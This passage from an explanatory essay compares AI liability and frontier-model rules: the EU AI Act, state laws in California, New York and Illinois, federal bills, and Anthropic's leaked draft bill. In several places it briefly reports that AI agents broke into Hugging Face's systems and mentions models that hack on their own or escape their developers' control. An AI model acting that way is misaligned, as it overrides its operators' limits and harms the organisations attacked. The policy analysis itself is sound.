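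Negotiators agreed on binding duties that December, but the three governments won some concessions. The duties for most general models were light, open-weight models were exempt from some of them, and companies could use a code of practice to show that they comply.

The Act calls a developer a *provider*. According to CSIS, the Act's basic duties start at about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold. The provider must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training data, and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

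The Act presumes such a risk above 10^25 operations, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models. Providers of these models have four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

CSIS cites estimates that about eighteen models were above this threshold in May 2026, compared with three above the American one. The code of practice also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Its deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to someone's health or property. Companies that sign the code must use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

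Europe's fines are also far larger. A provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

California's failed bill, SB 1047, went further than the EU AI Act in some respects. European legislators never seriously considered a shutdown requirement or rules for computing providers like those in the bill. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

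### When a deployer becomes a provider

One way a company that builds on someone else's model can take on a provider's duties is by changing the model substantially. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests treating a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original used 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25, far more than a law firm would use to fine-tune the model on its old contracts.

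The company may not know how much computing power went into the original model, a problem similar to the one Appenzeller raised about training costs. In that case, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. A company that exceeds the cutoff is responsible only for its changes, not for the whole model.

The other way concerns finished systems. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the stricter duties. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. This follows the least-cost avoider principle fairly well, because the employer chose the high-risk use and the chatbot's developer may not know about it.

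Rules on the use of AI have proved difficult to put into practice. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026, to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal kept the core duties for general models, which had applied since August 2025. This difference counts against the view that regulating use is simpler than regulating development, although the high-risk rules cover many more companies and were always going to need more detail.

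### Two European directives on liability

In September 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue when someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's carelessness had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who allege negligence must therefore rely on the law of each member state.

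The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it does more to answer the misuse objection. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question American courts have not settled. Liability is strict, so a victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows they are likely.

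Under the directive, a manufacturer is also no less liable when a third party's act contributed to the damage. In the ransomware example, a developer whose model was defective could not reduce what it owed the patient's family by blaming the attacker. It could still argue that the model was not defective, because a product need only provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no model can resist every trick.

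The directive would leave some losses from a catastrophe uncompensated. Individuals can claim for death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but businesses cannot claim for lost sales, so the 10,000 shops that closed in the earlier example would get nothing. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes such a model is therefore exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid product may be liable for its defects.

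### Have the predicted costs appeared?

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that companies would leave California, withhold models, stop releasing them openly or never get started. The first official figures on SB 53 are not due until January 2027. California's Office of Emergency Services must then begin yearly reports on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must begin reporting on whistleblowers. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

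Even those figures may be of little use. California's report will combine the incidents and leave out company names. If it lists none, that could mean that models are safe, that companies failed to report, or that the definition excludes almost everything that goes wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, the last explanation is quite likely. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

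Two assessments provide a rough baseline from before the law. CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. Another tracker graded companies on promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic got a B minus, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. Both assessments are advocates' or outsiders' judgments of voluntary conduct, but repeating them would show whether companies disclose more once the law requires it.

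For most of the predicted costs, the text of the laws gives companies little reason to behave as opponents feared:

- **Relocation.** New York's law covers any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates in the state, so moving a head office would not avoid it.
- **Startups.** A company with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to write a safety plan. If it trains a model above the computing threshold, it must publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.
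- **Open weights.** A developer that publishes weights must release the same reports as one that sells access. It doesn't have to control the copies.
- **Training.** The Yale Journal on Regulation carried a warning that contradictory state laws would force developers to alter their training schedules, since they cannot afford 50 separate training runs. The three frontier laws are not contradictory, and none of them tells a developer how to train.

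Developers restricted important models in 2026, but the best-known cases were not caused by frontier safety laws. Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and a federal export order led the company to switch off two models for everyone. In Europe, Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold a multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, because of an unpredictable regulatory environment. This is evidence that regulation can reduce people's access to open-weight models, but it is weak evidence about frontier safety rules because Meta's dispute with European regulators was mainly about using personal data for training.

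The Illinois audit requirement is the most plausible future cost to developers. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that no infrastructure exists anywhere to carry out such audits credibly. Many specialists also depend on the large developers for work or access, which makes independent auditors hard to find. Illinois gave the market until 2028 to produce auditors, and guaranteed yearly demand may help. If it doesn't, companies could pay high prices for uninformative audits.

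Researchers looking for subtler effects could check whether developers keep their models just below 10^26 operations. But developers also have a financial reason to use less computing power, so a cluster of models below that threshold would not prove that the law caused it. It is also hard to tell whether the law deterred people from founding startups, especially during an investment boom that could hide a moderate loss.

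If these studies eventually find no harm, that would support disclosure laws but would be weak evidence about whether liability would drive developers away. SB 53 created no liability for what users do, and it capped each penalty at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that can incur one. It also required practices that, according to the bill's own findings, the major developers had already adopted. A company could willingly comply with SB 53 and still refuse to release a model if it had to pay for every attack the model helped with.

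Lawsuits are a better test of how liability affects what developers release. If an American court held a developer liable for a user's crime, or if Europeans began to win claims under the new directive, researchers could compare releases in each country before and after. They would still need to determine whether a company withheld a model because it feared unfair verdicts or because the model was too dangerous to release.

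## What do AI companies now ask legislators for?

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed the Illinois audit law in 2026. The leading developers now argue less about whether a law should bind them and more about who should be liable for serious harm and whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

In 2025, the industry's largest campaign was for *preemption*, the overriding of state law by federal law. The House of Representatives voted in May to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A16z supported this ban on enforcement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws.

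### A liability shield in Illinois

The most direct request for protection from liability came in Illinois. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not have been liable for critical harms caused by its frontier model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

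*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) explains that the bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition included harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons made with a model's help. The bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan.

Because of this threshold, the shield oddly gave developers more protection when the harm was greater. If a developer's carelessness helped an attacker kill ten people, their families could sue for negligence, but if it helped him kill a thousand, the families could recover from the developer only by proving recklessness, which usually means knowingly disregarding a serious risk. In the earlier invented example, the $4 million safeguard would not save a merely careless developer any money.

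The shield would also have given developers more reason to avoid learning about their models' dangers. A developer that had never tested its model for weapons knowledge could say that it had not disregarded a known danger. A court might have found it reckless to refuse to test at all, but a half-hearted test would probably have been enough to avoid that finding.

A cap on damages or a shared insurance fund would give developers the protection from ruin they may reasonably want and still pay victims something. SB 3444 would have left victims with the whole loss. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants punitive damages for near misses, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, said recklessness is not the usual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities.

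OpenAI supported the bill in April. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it the same month, objecting to a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required published plans for public safety and child protection. According to Munis, SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

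OpenAI changed its position in May. *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a report that Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI had called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer then wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and had said nothing about the safe harbor.

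This is hard to accept in full, because the safe harbor was the bill's main provision and the official synopsis describes it in the first substantive sentence. A company that testifies for such a bill can expect people to think it wants the safe harbor. A reader of Miller's post offered a kinder explanation, that sponsors often file a bill in its most ambitious form to leave room for bargaining. Even if Cunningham did that, it wouldn't explain why OpenAI praised the draft.

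OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed SB 315, which began as SB 3261 and became the Illinois audit law. OpenAI had dropped its support for statutory immunity, but it still argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it had no duty to warn anyone.

### What the White House would stop states from doing

The misuse objection also reached federal policy. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress from March, proposes overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It names three things that states should not be allowed to do:

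- regulate AI development;
- unduly burden people's use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it;
- penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

The last item is the misuse objection. But the White House also wants states to keep enforcing "laws of general applicability against AI developers and users", including laws on fraud and consumer protection. The two recommendations conflict if a general law makes a developer pay for harm that a criminal caused.

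The family of the hospital patient who died after a ransomware attack would sue the developer for negligence, a general area of law that also covers barges, landlords and laboratories. Their lawyer would argue that the family is seeking compensation for the developer's own carelessness, not a penalty for the attacker's crime. The developer's lawyer would reply that a large award of damages is effectively a penalty, and that without the crime there would have been nothing to pay for. If Congress copied the White House's wording into a statute, judges would have to choose between these readings, and the family's claim would depend on their choice.

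In the easier cases, a state could not pass the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, which would make a careful developer pay for a terrorist's attack. A suit like *Garcia* could continue, because a user's suicide is not a third party's crime. In the autumn of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability exemption for AI companies. His rejection fits the narrower reading better than the broader one.

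The restriction on burdening the use of AI gets less attention, but it matters to anyone who wants to regulate use instead of development. Employers can lawfully choose between job applicants without AI, so a state law that requires extra paperwork only when they use AI to choose might count as an undue burden. If so, states would have trouble regulating either development or use, except through laws that were not written with AI in mind.

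Congress could fill the gap, but the White House asks little of it. The White House opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI and prefers existing regulators and industry-led standards. It asks that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan for possible dangers in consultation with developers. It does not ask Congress to require a safety plan, a test or an incident report. The administration evidently did not think consultation was always enough, because three months later it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

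### What federal bills would put on developers and deployers

Two bills from 2025 show how widely members of Congress differ on how to divide responsibility. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Deployers would be liable like developers if they substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act, from Republican Cynthia Lummis, would instead protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the developers' tools to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documentation on how the model works and where it fails, and reckless developers would get no protection.

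The RISE Act is easier to defend than SB 3444. In the example of the contract program, the lawyer can check a draft before it goes to the client, already has a professional duty to do so, and usually carries insurance. That makes the lawyer the least-cost avoider for many mistakes. The RISE Act would not protect a developer whose model wrote ransomware, because the attacker is not a professional serving a client. But a professional may be unable to detect some errors, however good the documentation. The client would then have no claim against the developer and perhaps none against a lawyer who had taken reasonable care.

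Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has drafted a much larger bill, abbreviated TRUMP AMERICA AI. *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care in design and operation to prevent foreseeable harm. The Federal Trade Commission would set minimum safeguards, and state attorneys general could seek damages for residents. It would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms. A separate title of the bill covers developer and deployer liability, a federal right to sue and the registration of foreign developers, much as the AI LEAD Act does.

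The duty of care in Blackburn's draft protects only "users of such chatbot". It would cover a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to harm himself, but not the hospital patient, who never used the model. The misuse objection is mostly about people like her, so this duty does not address that dispute.

In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, aimed at frontier developers. It takes its threshold of 10^26 operations and much of its definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws. Developers would have to publish reports on new models and report incidents, and those with more than $500 million in revenue would also need a safety plan and outside audits.

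Their draft is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model, and any failure of its safeguards, as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. That would probably have covered the breach of Hugging Face in July, if the model involved was above the computing threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored the law for 90 days could owe $90 million.

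The audits would also go further than those in Illinois. Auditors would need a federal licence and would conduct audits at least twice a year. They would check whether a developer follows its plan and judge whether the plan is good enough, meaning whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to the risk-utility test in product liability law, but it would apply before anyone is hurt. A negative finding would not automatically stop a release. The draft's penalties are for failing to hire an auditor, give access, keep records or report honestly.

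Unusually, the draft gives a liability shield to auditors but not to developers. If a catastrophe followed a careless audit, the victims could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The shield might attract firms to a new and risky business, but losing their licence would be almost the only penalty they faced for careless work.

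| Proposal | What the developer would owe | What the deployer would owe | Effect on victims' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Damages for defective designs and missing warnings | Damages if it substantially modifies or deliberately misuses the system | New federal right to sue |
| RISE Act | Documentation, in exchange for immunity when professionals use its tools | The professional remains responsible to the client | Fewer claims against developers |
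| Blackburn's draft | Reasonable care to protect chatbot users | Liability under a separate title | New federal right to sue |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Reports on new models and incidents, plus a safety plan and audits for large developers | No frontier duties | Claims under state common law continue |

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate what happens after a developer releases a model, and the draft preserves every remedy under state common law, so the patient's family could sue for negligence. This division of work is close to what a16z recommends, except that Congress would impose duties on developers. The override and the main duties would both expire after three years, so state rules would not stay blocked after those duties lapsed.

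The draft would also raise the fines for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with the help of AI, so legislators evidently can punish criminal misuse and regulate developers at the same time.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among its first five cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties, which vary with the developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports.

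### A duty of care returns in the Senate

By the time Congress returned from its summer break, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. Senators were asking who is liable when a model hacks someone on its own, a question that a law aimed only at people who misuse AI does not settle.

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their proposal included a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe models, let companies challenge those decisions in court, and bar states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

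A duty to take reasonable care was the core of SB 1047, but legislators in California, New York and Illinois had left it out of the laws they passed. Cruz had led the Senate campaign for a ban on state AI laws a year earlier. He may have found the duty easier to accept as part of a national standard, or the summer's incidents may have changed what a Republican could support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons.

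Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reports that the negotiators soon disagreed over how far to go, and by the end of the month Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks had reached a standstill. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven House bills had reached a vote of the full House, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from advanced developers.

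Some Democrats wanted to go further on liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. The draft came out on the same day as a plan from Cantwell to address catastrophic risks.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying the draft contained "sensible policies" it had promoted since June. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack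 or a model escaping its developer's control.

Independent evaluators would assess the developer and its models, and would have to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

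Safety advocates objected strongly. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The draft would also override state frontier laws, as the FRONTIER Act would, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

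The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider how *not* blocking it might harm the public. The omission matters a little less than it seems, because the government's whole case would be about that danger. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. A model that could help someone make a virus might not pose an imminent risk until a particular person was close to trying, and if its weights were public by then, a court order would achieve nothing.

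Anthropic had good reasons to want a judge involved after the White House's intervention over Mythos and the June export order, since it might reasonably want protection from officials who restrict a model for political reasons. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would also bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. It would therefore remove some existing powers as well as add a new one.

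Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to the criticism by saying that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. As with OpenAI in Illinois, public criticism led the company to change its position within days or weeks, which is a reason to judge companies by the text they circulate as well as their stated principles.

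### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. As of early December, Congress had not passed a frontier AI law. Bills that do not pass by the end of a Congress expire, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could veto any bill the new majority passes.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects states to keep passing their own laws but thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The companies' bargaining position has probably weakened. In 2025, they could hope for preemption of state laws without giving anything in return, but every serious federal proposal on frontier models since the summer has paired preemption with duties for developers.

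### Laboratories, investors and chipmakers

The firmest denials of the danger come from outside the companies that build frontier models. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The firmest opposition to new law has come from businesses that invest in AI companies or supply them. A16z has softened its position since 2024 but still wants states not to regulate AI development. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. The next month, he complained that prominent people had done a lot of damage by predicting doom, and he questioned the motives of AI executives who ask governments for regulation.

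These differences partly reflect who would have to comply. A frontier developer that already tests its models and writes safety plans loses little from a law requiring both. It may gain if its rivals must do the same, since it no longer has to worry that a less careful company will release a model first. An investor with stakes in hundreds of startups gains much less from such rules and worries about what further rules might follow. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone, so anything that slows the training or sale of models threatens its revenue.

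The laboratories' requests also do not fully match their statements about the danger. SB 315 does not make developers pay for catastrophes, and the published accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no such rule. If the leading developers think a disaster is a realistic possibility, they presumably realise that the victims might go uncompensated. They could answer that prevention matters more than payment. Compulsory insurance or a shared fund could help prevent disasters and compensate victims, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made such a measure its main request.

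Both camps have spent heavily on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a16z were early backers of Leading the Future, a political group that opposed candidates who favoured strict state laws. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

### Did supporters of use-based rules support one?

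If critics of frontier laws sincerely prefer rules on use, at least some of them should support such rules when legislators propose them. Colorado's 2024 AI law is a good test. It covers systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers must manage the risk of discrimination, assess the system's effects, and tell people when it has contributed to a decision against them. Developers must also take reasonable care and give deployers the information they need. The law does not cover a general model that nobody uses for such decisions, however powerful it is.

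Technology trade groups campaigned to weaken or delay the law. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and soon asked for changes. In a special session in August 2025, a compromise collapsed over how developers and deployers should share liability, and legislators only postponed the start date from February to June 2026. Trump singled out the law in an order that December, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups.

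Hospitals, banks and employers did not want to be solely liable for flaws in software they had bought, and developers did not want to be liable for how customers used it. Regulating how AI is used instead of how it is developed did not settle this dispute, though the harms at issue were now more ordinary than engineered viruses.

Opposing Colorado's law is not always inconsistent. Perault, who mainly wants prosecutors to enforce existing laws, can reject Colorado's paperwork without contradicting himself. Others may object to the law's vague definitions or its cost to small employers, and the European Union has struggled with similar rules. But critics who tell legislators to regulate high-risk applications instead of models, then oppose a law that does roughly that, need to name a use-based law they would accept, because otherwise they are in effect asking for no new rules.

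### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Each side accuses the other of arguing for profit. The more elaborate charge is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, had made a similar charge in 2023. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's example of laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because they profited from them.

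Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which counts against this charge. The laws that did pass are also poorly suited to keeping out startups, because most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Above that line, the laws could still slightly favor the largest companies. If compliance cost every large developer a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million but 0.05 percent for one with $20 billion.

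Capture can also mean that companies get rules that are too weak, and there is better evidence for that. A federal law that overrode stricter state laws, let developers choose and pay unlicensed auditors, and gave no agency the power to raise standards would suit every large developer. Critics found all of those features in Anthropic's draft. SB 3444 would also have suited large developers, because publishing a document would have protected them from the largest claims they could ever face. Legislators suspicious of capture should therefore worry more about which rules companies ask for than about the fact that they ask for rules.

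Critics of frontier laws have financial interests too. A16z would profit if the startups it funds could never be liable for misuse, and Nvidia profits when companies train more models. Advocacy groups raise money by warning of danger, and academics on both sides have had ties to AI companies. If a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, readers would have to reject almost every argument in this debate.

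A company's motive matters when legislators have to take its claim on trust. Suppose a company would call a bill ruinous 90 percent of the time if it was ruinous and 80 percent of the time if it wasn't. A legislator who thought the bill had a 50 percent chance of being ruinous should raise her estimate only to about 53 percent after hearing the complaint. The same caution applies when a developer says its new model is too dangerous to release, a claim that flatters its engineers, unless outsiders can test the model.

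Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Anthropic opposed a liability shield that would have protected it from ruinous lawsuits, although doing so also earned it a reputation for responsibility and embarrassed a rival. OpenAI's detailed account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face is more convincing than a denial would have been, because critics and potential plaintiffs could use it against the company.

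Readers can assess most of the arguments about liability without trusting the companies that make them. They can check whether a developer can monitor a model after publishing its weights, or whether a law firm knows more about its clients than the developer does. A legislator can test a16z's warning that strict filters block legitimate work by measuring how many legitimate requests a filter refuses.
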